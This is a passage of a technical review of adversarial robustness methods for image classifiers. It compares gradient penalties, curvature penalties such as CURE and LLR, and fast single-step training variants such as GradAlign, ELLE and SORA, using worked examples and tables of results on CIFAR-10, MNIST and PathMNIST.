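| 0.286 | 0.365 | 0.693 | 0.865 | 2.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.544 | 1.701 | 2.075 | 3.627 |

The bound with curvature is never too low, and it is much closer to the true value than the Lipschitz bound. But a gradient penalty reduces only its gradient term. The curvature term exceeds the gradient term when ε is above 2‖g‖/C, which is 0.136 here. If training halved the gradient without changing C, this threshold would fall to 0.068.

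ReLU networks can be worse, because their slope jumps. Suppose the loss contains the term

$$100\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.001)$$

and the training image is at t = 0. The slope there is zero, so the penalty is zero too, and double backpropagation can't reduce the term because the unit is switched off. At t = 0.01 the term has already reached 0.9. No finite C covers the jump at t = 0.001.

Finlay and Oberman handle such cases with a modulus of continuity, ω(ε). This is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate, over all inputs and all perturbations up to size ε. In the ReLU example, ω(0.01) is 1, and an input just below the jump reaches this value. For a smooth loss, ω(ε) is at most Cε²/2. Finlay and Oberman omit the factor of 1/2, probably by mistake, since their formula for the penalty strength λ is correct only with it.

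Their bound for a single image then follows directly. Write m(x) for the correct class's lead. No perturbation up to size ε can change the label if

$$m(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_{*}$$

A large lead, a small gradient and a small linearisation error are together enough for robustness. Computing the lead and the gradient takes one evaluation of the network and one of its gradient. The error term is the same for every image, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling perturbed images and fitting an extreme value distribution, so the result does not certify robustness.

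The next table compares the minimum accuracy that this estimate implies with the accuracy they measured under attack on CIFAR-10, both under a maximum-norm limit on the perturbation. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the true robust accuracy.

| Training | Estimated minimum, 2/255 | Measured, 2/255 | Estimated minimum, 8/255 | Measured, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 29.18% | 0% | 1.06% |
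| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 80.60% | 75.08% | 0% | 29.59% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 79.34% | 81.53% | 44.70% | 41.31% |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 83.98% | 83.20% | 0% | 46.10% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 73.41% | 77.14% | 41.68% | 53.98% |

The estimated minimum accuracy is too high in three places. For the weaker penalty at 2/255, it is 5.5 points above the measured accuracy, more than one would expect from chance with 1,000 test images. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images and attribute this to the difficulty of estimating ω. The estimate can also be far too low, as it is at 8/255 for the network trained on PGD at 2/255.

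Finlay and Oberman's measurements suggest that the penalty reduces the linearisation error as well as the gradient. Under the L2 norm, the strong penalty cut the average gradient of the new loss from 3.05 to 0.35 and the linearisation error ω(0.5) from 1.80 to 0.02. PGD training at 8/255 gave similar figures, 0.40 and 0.02. Finlay and Oberman attribute the smaller error to their finite differences, which respond to some of the curvature, but their step was only a fiftieth of the 0.5 distance. They didn't measure a network trained by exact double backpropagation, so the gradient penalty itself may have been responsible.

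They also used randomised smoothing, which does give a guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, and the guarantee covers this vote rather than the network's answer on the image alone. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the strongly penalised network had 37% certified accuracy, compared with 8% for the ordinary one and 43% for a network that Cohen and colleagues had trained for smoothing. At a budget of 1, the strongly penalised network had 10%, no better than guessing.

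### One gradient and the most sensitive direction

Even if the network were perfectly linear around the image, the input gradient might not point in the most sensitive direction. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) offers this as the reason gradient penalties and FGSM training don't protect well enough against iterative attacks.

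Their argument concerns the Jacobian J of the logits. Its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, is the furthest that an input step of length 1 can move the logits, to first order. The matching input direction is the dominant singular vector. A standard way to find it is the power method, which starts from any vector v and repeats

$$u\leftarrow Jv,\qquad v\leftarrow J^{\top}u$$

scaling both vectors to length 1 each time. The first operation is a forward pass through the linearised network and the second is a backward pass.

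The input gradient comes from a single backward pass because, in matrix form, the earlier formula for it is

$$\nabla_xL=J^{\top}(p-y)$$

where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss therefore chooses the starting direction p − y in the space of logits. If that isn't the logit direction that J amplifies most, one pass may end up far from the dominant singular vector.

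Suppose the Jacobian J of the logits with respect to the input is diag(3, 1), and the backward pass starts from the vector (0.1, 1). The backward pass gives (0.3, 1), and a step of length 1 in that direction moves the logits by 1.29. Another forward and backward pass gives (2.7, 1), and a step of length 1 in this new direction moves the logits by 2.83. The most that any step of length 1 can move the logits is 3.

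Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising an operator norm, which generalises the spectral norm to other ways of measuring the input step and the change in the logits. The proof needs these conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the whole budget around the image lies in one region where no unit switches on or off.
- The attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, measured in an Lq norm, and ignores the label.
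- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each new direction completely replaces the last.
- The norms for the input and the logits are each L1, L2 or L∞.

The condition on the attack matters most for gradient penalties, because moving the logits a long way need not change the label. Consider a classifier with two scores:

$$f_1=3x_1+0.5x_2,\qquad f_2=3x_1-0.5x_2$$

The dominant singular vector lies along x₁, with a singular value of 4.24. But changing x₁ shifts both scores equally, so it cannot change the prediction, which depends only on x₂. The input gradient of the loss lies along x₂, where the singular value is 0.71. Following the gradient therefore takes an attacker to the boundary by the shortest route, while the power method leads them to perturb x₁, which has no effect on the prediction.

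The same is true of any two-class classifier while it remains linear. With more classes, the best direction can change during an attack, because the loss puts more weight on whichever wrong class is becoming more probable. An iterative attack can use this change, but it isn't running a power method on the Jacobian. Roth and colleagues discuss the ordinary cross-entropy loss in an appendix but don't extend the theorem to it.

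Their experimental evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where perturbations from a ten-step attack aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian, computed up to the last hidden layer. They take this to confirm that the input gradient is a poor substitute. However, multiplying by Jᵀ stretches any vector towards the leading singular directions, so the input gradient should tend to align with them too. To support the claim, they would have to show that the gradient is much less well aligned than the iterative perturbations.

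Their own defence penalises the largest singular value at each training image, which it computes with several rounds of the power method. At equal clean accuracy, networks trained this way were as robust as adversarially trained ones under the ten-step attack. A penalty on each layer's spectral norm hardly helped. So penalising the true dominant direction works, although it takes as much computation as PGD training. But the main experiments included no network with an input-gradient penalty, so they don't show that the gradient's direction was inadequate.

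The later ImageNet results are evidence against a general version of the claim. The Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty kept 92% of the robust accuracy of its PGD-trained counterpart, even though the penalty measured one gradient per image. The same network collapsed when they used FGSM training, so Roth and colleagues were probably wrong to treat the two methods as sharing a weakness. The wrong direction may still explain part of the remaining gap, but curvature may too, and nobody has separated the two.

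Roth and colleagues also predict that penalising the Frobenius norm, as Jakubovitz and Giryes did, will work less well than penalising the spectral norm. (They describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, but it is the square root of the sum of their squares.) With ten classes, a Jacobian with a Frobenius norm of 1 could have one non-zero singular value of 1, or ten equal ones of 0.316. The penalty is the same for both, but an L2 attacker can move the logits more than three times as far in the first case.

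This weakness is limited because the spectral norm can never exceed the Frobenius norm, so a small enough Frobenius norm limits sensitivity in every direction. Penalising the squared Frobenius norm also penalises increases in the largest singular value most strongly, since the derivative with respect to each singular value s is 2s. The main drawback is that the penalty also reduces sensitivity in directions that were never dangerous, which could lower clean accuracy.

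### Several directions without input gradients

A method from August 2026 penalises several directions at once and never differentiates with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, start from the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12\big(z+|z|\big)$$

where z is the vector of inputs to a layer's ReLUs. Taking absolute values doesn't change the vector's length, so for a given z it can be written as a Householder reflection, which flips one direction v and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. The ReLU layer then becomes

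$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^{\top})z$$

with v the unit vector along z − |z|. For z = (3, −4, −3), v is (0, −0.8, −0.6), and the formula correctly gives (3, 0, 0).

Making this substitution in every layer splits the network into a fixed part, which has no activation functions, and a correction that depends on the image. For a network with L affine layers, the correction involves at most L − 1 independent directions. Johnson and Rim find their effect on the output by passing what each ReLU layer removed through the later layers without their activations. They add a random multiple of each result to the logits and penalise the network if its prediction changes.

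They tested this on a small convolutional MNIST network with seven such directions among its 784 pixels. AutoAttack fooled the ordinary network on 28.0% of images using perturbations up to a tenth of the image's L2 length. Removing the seven directions from those perturbations cut the success rate to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%. The seven directions clearly contribute to the attack, but they are not the most damaging ones available, since stepping along them one at a time fooled the network on only 7.8% of images, even with steps up to three times AutoAttack's limit.

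The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the budget as a fraction of the image's L2 length.

| Budget | Ordinary | Householder penalty | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

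Johnson and Rim regard the penalty's match with PGD training at budgets up to 0.02 as their main result. Matching at these budgets is a weak test, because at 0.02 the undefended network is only 0.4 points behind the best defended one. At larger budgets the penalty still helps a lot, but it does much worse than even three-step PGD training, which takes about the same time. An epoch took 12.7 seconds with the penalty, about 13.4 with three PGD steps and 110.5 with forty.

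They attribute the decline to the method describing the network in only one affine region, the inputs around the image that keep the same units on, while PGD can follow the loss into other regions. The directions also don't depend on the label, so, like the dominant singular vector, they may not lead towards the nearest decision boundary.

The description is approximate even inside that region when a layer has more than one inactive unit. In the example above, changing z slightly along (0, 0.6, −0.8) leaves the ReLU's output at (3, 0, 0), because both inactive units stay off. With v fixed, the Householder formula passes the whole change through. The method could therefore penalise directions that the network doesn't respond to.

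### How to test for gradient masking

Saturation and jumps in slope can also cause gradient masking, which misleads whoever is testing the network. In the journal version of their paper, Finlay and Oberman list other causes, including non-differentiable components, randomness in the gradient and numerically unstable calculations. They note that researchers had come to distrust any defence based on small gradients.

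This distrust was well founded. As Johnson and Rim recount, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner surveyed the defences from a single conference in 2018, found that most relied on obscured gradients, and showed how to get around them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks adapted to them. Its attacks reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure. None of the thirteen was an input-gradient penalty, so this is a warning about weak tests rather than direct evidence against the penalty.

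One of those defences masked gradients on purpose by replacing the ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can then alter which values survive, making the output jump, so the gradient is no use for choosing a larger step. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks that need only the network's outputs when the loss is this hard to differentiate. If a defence has a non-differentiable layer, an attacker can also use the real layer in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. If the network is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

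A gradient-free attack should not beat a well-run gradient attack by much. The best tests of gradient penalties, by Finlay and Oberman and by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, included a gradient-free attack, so the accuracies they report reflect any weakness it exposed.

If a small input gradient reflects real robustness, adversarial images transferred from another network should do less damage than a direct attack. This was true of Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks and the penalised Swin Transformer, but transferred images did more damage to distilled networks. The network trained with the Householder penalty also passes this test, with 94.9% accuracy under direct attack at a budget of 0.075, 97.3% on images from a second network trained the same way, and 98.5% on images from the undefended network.

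Once an attack has converged, more steps should barely change the measured accuracy, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found when they doubled AutoAttack's iterations. If accuracy kept falling, the original test would have stopped too soon. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that extra steps cannot fix an attack whose loss measures success poorly. For a saturated network, the attacker should maximise a difference between logits or target a particular wrong class, as distillation shows.

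Another check for gradient masking is to increase the attack budget, because no classifier can stay accurate once the attacker can turn any image into a grey square. The penalised networks do lose accuracy as the budget grows. The test also reveals curvature, because even without gradient masking, a network's loss can be flat near an image while the network is vulnerable to larger perturbations.

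These checks make gradient masking an unlikely explanation for the best results with gradient penalties. Masking isn't needed to explain many of the poor results either, because plain FGSM was enough to defeat Seck and colleagues' networks. But standard checks can't rule masking out completely. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy broke all thirteen defences they studied, and they argue that an attack has to be designed for the defence it targets. No one seems to have published an attack designed for networks trained with an input-gradient penalty.

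## Can training also penalise the error of the linear estimate?

Several defences keep the linear estimate of the loss and also train the network to make that estimate accurate. Some penalise curvature at the image, while others penalise the gap between the loss and its linear estimate at other points within the budget. The versions built for single-step adversarial training prevent its collapse in many settings, but under AutoAttack the resulting networks are only about as robust as those trained with two PGD steps.

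### Small gradients and low curvature

Gradient size and curvature are different training targets. Consider two losses that depend on a single input t:

$$L_A(t)=1+5t,\qquad L_B(t)=1+50t^2$$

If the image is at t = 0 and the budget is 0.1, an attacker can raise either loss to 1.5. The first loss is steep and linear, so a gradient penalty would reduce its slope, while a curvature penalty would be zero. The second is flat at the image but bends sharply, so only the curvature penalty would help.

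The two targets aren't symmetrical, though, because the usual log loss is never negative. Suppose the linear estimate is wrong by at most γ anywhere within the budget. If we take the attacker's best step in reverse, the estimate falls to L(x) − ε‖g‖*, where g is the input gradient and * marks the dual norm. The true loss there is at most γ higher, and it can't be below zero, so ε‖g‖* is at most L(x) + γ. The worst-case loss is then limited too:

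$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\le\;L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_*+\gamma\;\le\;2L(x)+2\gamma$$

If a network fits an image well and its loss is nearly linear around it, the gradient there must be small. The first loss above can be so steep only because it is already 1. In the logistic example, the resulting upper limit on the worst-case loss is 0.315 at a budget of 0.1 and 2.57 at 0.5, while the true values are 0.241 and 1.701. A small gradient does not ensure that the curvature is also small.

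### Penalising curvature at the image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proposed a penalty called CURE. The formula appears in *The Dark Side* (2022), a paper on attacks against machine learning for chip design:

$$R=\|\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\|^2$$

The defender computes the input gradient, takes a step of length h along its direction z, computes the gradient again, and penalises the squared length of the difference, R. For a short step, R is close to h²‖Hz‖², where H is the Hessian with respect to the input, so the penalty measures curvature along z. The gradient's direction is a sensible choice because adversarial directions tend to have high curvature.

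The logistic example, in which tripling the weights saturates the loss, shows how much the step length matters.

| Weights multiplied by | Squared gradient norm | CURE penalty, h = 0.1 | CURE penalty, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.100 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.016 | 149 |

With a short step, tripling the weights lowers the penalty, as it does for a gradient penalty. But tripling them raises the penalty steeply when the step is 0.5, which is long enough to cross the decision boundary 0.4 away. CURE can therefore discourage saturation if its step length h is long enough.

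Each update has to differentiate through two input gradients. By Etmann's way of counting, that takes about 143 multiplications for an 18-layer network, twice as many as a plain gradient penalty and half as many as seven-step PGD training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report robustness comparable to adversarial training, though their claim predates AutoAttack and so rests on older tests. They find the result somewhat surprising, since earlier work had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The inequality above explains much of this result, because a linear loss does harm when it is steep, and a low loss that stays linear across the budget can't be steep. *The Dark Side* also reports that CURE made networks more robust with very little loss of accuracy in tasks such as finding the parts of a chip layout that are likely to print badly.

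Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, look for the direction of greatest curvature instead of relying on the gradient's direction. They start from a guarantee. For two classes, let f be the correct class's lead. Any perturbation that changes the label must satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_p\;\ge\;\max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{R,\;\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_{p^*}+\tfrac{R}{2}K_R}\right\}$$

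where K_R is the largest norm of the Hessian of f within a distance R. For the earlier score f = 1 − x₁ − kx₂², where DeepFool returns 1 whatever k is, the guarantee gives 0.62 when k is 1 and 0.39 when k is 4 (the true distances are 0.87 and 0.48). It is cautious, but unlike DeepFool's distance it gets shorter as the boundary bends towards the image, so training has a reason to keep k small.

The penalty adds the gradient norm and the Hessian norm of the lead over each wrong class. Without the Hessian term, it becomes a cross-Lipschitz penalty. Training works as follows:

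1. For each image and each wrong class, draw a random direction v.
2. Move v ten times in the direction that increases ‖Hv‖, scaling it back to length 1 each time. Each step uses products of the Hessian with a vector, which take about as much computation as backpropagation.
3. Hold v fixed and update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss, the gradient norms and ‖Hv‖.

With ten classes, this means 90 search steps per image, compared with seven for the usual PGD training. The method also needs smooth activation functions, because the Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero wherever it exists. Mustafa and colleagues measure the Hessian only at the image, so they have to assume that it changes little nearby.

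Mustafa and colleagues tested the method with 50-step PGD, using ten random restarts and two different losses, and kept the worse result for the network. On MNIST, the method matched the cross-Lipschitz penalty and adversarial training up to a budget of 4.0 and beat the cross-Lipschitz penalty beyond that. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, it beat the cross-Lipschitz penalty but was worse than adversarial training up to the same budget. Both datasets are small, and Mustafa and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. If 4.0 is an L2 length on the usual pixel scale, it is more than twice the average perturbation that fooled Yan and colleagues' best MNIST network, so the two papers may use different scales.

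### Searching for the largest error

A penalty on curvature at the image can miss a bend further away. Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search the whole budget for the place where the linear estimate is worst. Their local linearity regularisation (LLR) minimises

$$L(x)+\lambda\gamma+\mu\,|\delta\cdot g|,\qquad \gamma=\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot g\big|$$

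where δ is the perturbation within the budget that makes γ largest. The defender finds δ by gradient steps, as in PGD, then penalises both the error there and the change that the linear estimate predicts. Qin and colleagues write that this needs far fewer steps than adversarial training.

The earlier loss 4t(1 − t) suggests why a short search might be enough. At t = 1 the loss is 0, so single-step training finds nothing to correct, but the linear estimate is too high by 4, so γ is 4. LLR can therefore detect the curvature at a point past the peak, whereas adversarial training needs a point near the peak.

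In other cases, LLR is much closer to adversarial training than its formula suggests. If δ points uphill and the loss curves upwards along it, setting λ and μ to 1 makes the other terms cancel, leaving L(x + δ). The defender is then training on a perturbed image, chosen to maximise the error of the linear estimate rather than the loss. When the gradient is small, even this difference disappears, because γ is then almost exactly the change in the loss. The method's success therefore can't show by itself that linearity is what helps.

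The gradient term can also miss steep slopes in other directions, because it measures the slope only along δ. For the loss 1 + 5x₁ + 50x₂², with the image at the origin and an L2 budget of 0.1, the linear estimate is worst along x₂. The slope there is zero, so the gradient term vanishes despite the slope of 5 along x₁. LLR penalises an error of 0.5, but an attacker who combines the two directions can raise the loss by 0.625.

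### Linearity penalties for single-step training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, had a narrower aim, which was to keep FGSM pointing in a useful direction. Their regulariser, GradAlign, is

$$\Omega=1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(x),\;\nabla_xL(x+\eta)\big)$$

where η is uniform random noise within the budget. The defender adds λΩ to the loss on single-step adversarial images, usually with λ = 0.2.

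GradAlign ignores the size of the gradient, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out. It therefore also misses some kinds of curvature. In logistic regression, the input gradient always points the same way, so GradAlign's penalty Ω is zero even at the budget where the first-order estimate is less than a third of the true loss. Ignoring size suits single-step training, which uses the linear model only to choose the direction of the perturbation.

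Mehouachi and Jabari connect this idea to CURE. Under an L2 budget, the worst perturbation has length ε and points along the gradient at the perturbed image itself. One can look for it by repeatedly recomputing the gradient and taking a new step from the original image. They prove that this process converges if

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\|H\|}{\|g\|}<1$$

CURE lowers the curvature, which is the numerator of the ratio. GradAlign roughly encourages the gradient at the first perturbed image to point the right way already, so that a single step is enough. Shrinking the gradient can conflict with keeping the linear estimate accurate. If a penalty halves the gradient and leaves the curvature unchanged, the ratio doubles, and the gradient at the image becomes a less reliable guide to the worst perturbation.

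GradAlign requires double backpropagation. ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by using only loss values. In *SORA*, Teymourian and colleagues describe its steps. The defender draws two random points a and b within the budget and a random point c = (1 − α)a + αb on the line between them. The penalty is

$$\big|L(c)-(1-\alpha)L(a)-\alpha L(b)\big|^2$$

The ELLE penalty is zero if the loss is linear along the line between a and b, however steep the loss is. For a quadratic loss, the quantity inside the bars has the same magnitude as ½α(1 − α)(a − b)ᵀH(a − b), so ELLE measures curvature along a random direction. It needs three extra loss values and no input gradient.

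Testing random directions can easily miss the dangerous ones. If the loss curves in only one of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction picks up on average 1/3,072 of that curvature. Random tests can still detect a collapse, because the loss then seems to curve sharply in almost every direction. Teymourian and colleagues found that gradient alignment fell to about zero at random points and at attacked ones.

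*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a penalty on the linearisation error with a rescaled attack step. A smaller step can also prevent a collapse, so it is harder to attribute any gain to the penalty.

### Adjusting the attack instead of the network

SORA uses curvature to choose the length of the attack's step and adds no penalty. If the loss is quadratic along the FGSM direction p, two gradients are enough to locate its peak. Let g be the gradient at the start and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. The best step is

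$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

For the loss 4t(1 − t), the gradient is 4 at the start and −4 after a full step. The formula gives α* = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which is where the loss peaks. If the loss curves upwards, it has no peak, so SORA takes the longest allowed step.

Single-step training already computes g for the attack, and g′ needs only a small extension of the backward pass that updates the weights. To avoid an extra pass, Teymourian and colleagues use the result for the next batch of images. They keep a moving average v of the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁, replace the α in the numerator with 0.02, and cap the step at twice the budget. Each pixel then gets a random step between zero and α*, so the average step equals the budget when α* is at the cap.

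With a budget of 8/255, these settings shorten the step only when v drops below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that almost never happens, so SORA uses the maximum step nearly throughout training. Its results on these datasets therefore come from random starts and random step sizes, with almost no contribution from the second-order information.

### Results under AutoAttack

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA, GradAlign, ELLE and other methods with AutoAttack at 8/255, using three runs each. Their own method competes with the older ones, but they ran those with the settings their inventors recommended. PathMNIST is a set of small microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes. All the networks in the table are PreActResNet-18s, a common variant of ResNet-18.

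| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 82.61% | 42.48% | 0.00% | 60.34% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 82.40% | 42.49% | 20.67% | 45.71% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 83.74% | 40.63% | 19.70% | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% | 21.75% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 21.56% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
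| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78% | 42.30% | 20.72% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37% | 46.15% | 22.88% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that GradAlign prevents the collapse of FGSM training and narrows the gap to ten-step PGD. That holds for this network on CIFAR-100, where FGSM training collapsed completely without GradAlign. But on PathMNIST, training with GradAlign also collapsed. Teymourian and colleagues tried five GradAlign strengths from 0.2 to 1.0, and accuracy under ten-step PGD never exceeded 9%.

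SORA succeeds most clearly on PathMNIST. Removing its adaptive step size lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, but raised clean accuracy from 84.69% to 89.93%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack in a single run, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM.

The claim that SORA works everywhere without tuning is less convincing. Teymourian and colleagues chose two of its three settings on PathMNIST itself. On that dataset, raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 19.90%. Tuning also helps the older methods. ELLE reached 43.08% with a stronger penalty, close to SORA's three-run average of 43.56%, and N-FGSM reached 37.08% with half the usual step size.

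They also describe SORA as the only fast method that consistently matches or beats the best results, but their tables contain exceptions. With the CIFAR-10 network above, NuAT reached 45.90% under AutoAttack, 2 points more than SORA, though its clean accuracy was lower. On Tiny-ImageNet with a wide residual network, N-FGSM reached 16.58%, compared with 14.31% for SORA.

The best argument for SORA is that it needs little compute. It takes two forward and two backward passes per update, the same as ordinary single-step training. ELLE takes twice as long to train and uses three times as much memory. For GradAlign, Teymourian and colleagues count three forward and two backward passes, but they leave out the extra computation needed to differentiate through a gradient.

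### Does linearity itself bring the gain?

The CIFAR-10 results for GradAlign and random-start FGSM give a fairly clean comparison, because both methods used the same attack and differed only in the penalty. When random-start FGSM didn't collapse, the two were almost equally robust, at 42.48% and 42.49%. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same type of network, FGSM was slightly ahead, at 14.95% to 14.79%. With an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where some FGSM runs collapsed, GradAlign raised the average from 14.15% to 42.49%. So the penalty protects against collapse but otherwise adds little or no robustness.

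Small vision transformers, which are less prone to collapse, show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.91% with plain FGSM training, 21.93% with GradAlign and 22.05% with ELLE. The penalties did improve the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, raising clean accuracy from 38.04% to 43.42% with GradAlign and 45.02% with ELLE.

GradAlign doesn't search for a worst point, so an inner search can't explain its results. But its robustness is close to that of training with a second PGD step. In ten of eleven combinations of convolutional network and dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet), the two methods were within one percentage point of each other under AutoAttack. In the eleventh, some of the GradAlign runs appear to have collapsed. Keeping the gradient's direction constant may have much the same effect as correcting it with a second step. GradAlign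 has little practical advantage over two-step PGD, which takes only three forward and three backward passes and needs no double backpropagation.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign in two stages. First they aligned the network's logits instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. Then they removed the alignment and kept only the noise on the image, and training still didn't collapse. This suggests that much of GradAlign's benefit comes from the noise it uses to compare gradients. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from work with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

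The PathMNIST results are the best evidence that a linearity penalty can preserve robustness where adding noise fails to. ELLE kept 34.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM with a random start and N-FGSM both ended below 2%. But two-step PGD was 6 points more robust than ELLE and had higher clean accuracy. None of these comparisons includes CURE or LLR, so they don't show how much those methods gain from a better estimate.

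### When the penalty is too strong

Clean and robust accuracy both fall if training enforces linearity too strongly. Teymourian and colleagues varied the strength of ELLE's penalty and tested the networks with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| ELLE strength | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.74% | 45.10% | 79.80% | 40.52% |
| 4,000 | 81.12% | 44.27% | 83.52% | 43.08% |
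| 8,000 | 79.10% | 42.63% | 79.55% | 42.77% |
| 16,000 | 74.90% | 40.70% | 77.70% | 44.21% |
| 20,000 | 73.52% | 39.52% | 70.04% | 38.82% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 10 points lower with the strongest penalty than with the weakest, and robust accuracy was nearly 6 points lower. On PathMNIST, a moderate increase in the penalty helped at first, so the best strength depends on the dataset.

Part of the reason may be that a network's loss can become more linear just because its predictions become less confident. Dividing the weights in the logistic example by 10 cuts the linearisation error at a budget of 0.5 from 1.157 to 0.015, but it raises the ordinary loss and leaves the decision boundary where it was. If the penalty is strong enough, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the rise in the ordinary loss, and training then does less to separate the classes clearly.

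ELLE's penalty can also become so large that training fails numerically. With wide residual networks, Teymourian and colleagues saw values around 10²⁰, which often made the loss overflow. ELLE's average accuracy under AutoAttack with these networks was 16.89% on CIFAR-10 and 0.67% on CIFAR-100, but at least some of these poor results may come from numerical overflow rather than from enforcing local linearity.

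GradAlign seems to reduce clean accuracy much less at its recommended strength. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, its clean accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than that of the same training without the penalty, and 2.5 points higher than SORA's, though they argue that GradAlign restricts the network too much and so reduces clean accuracy.
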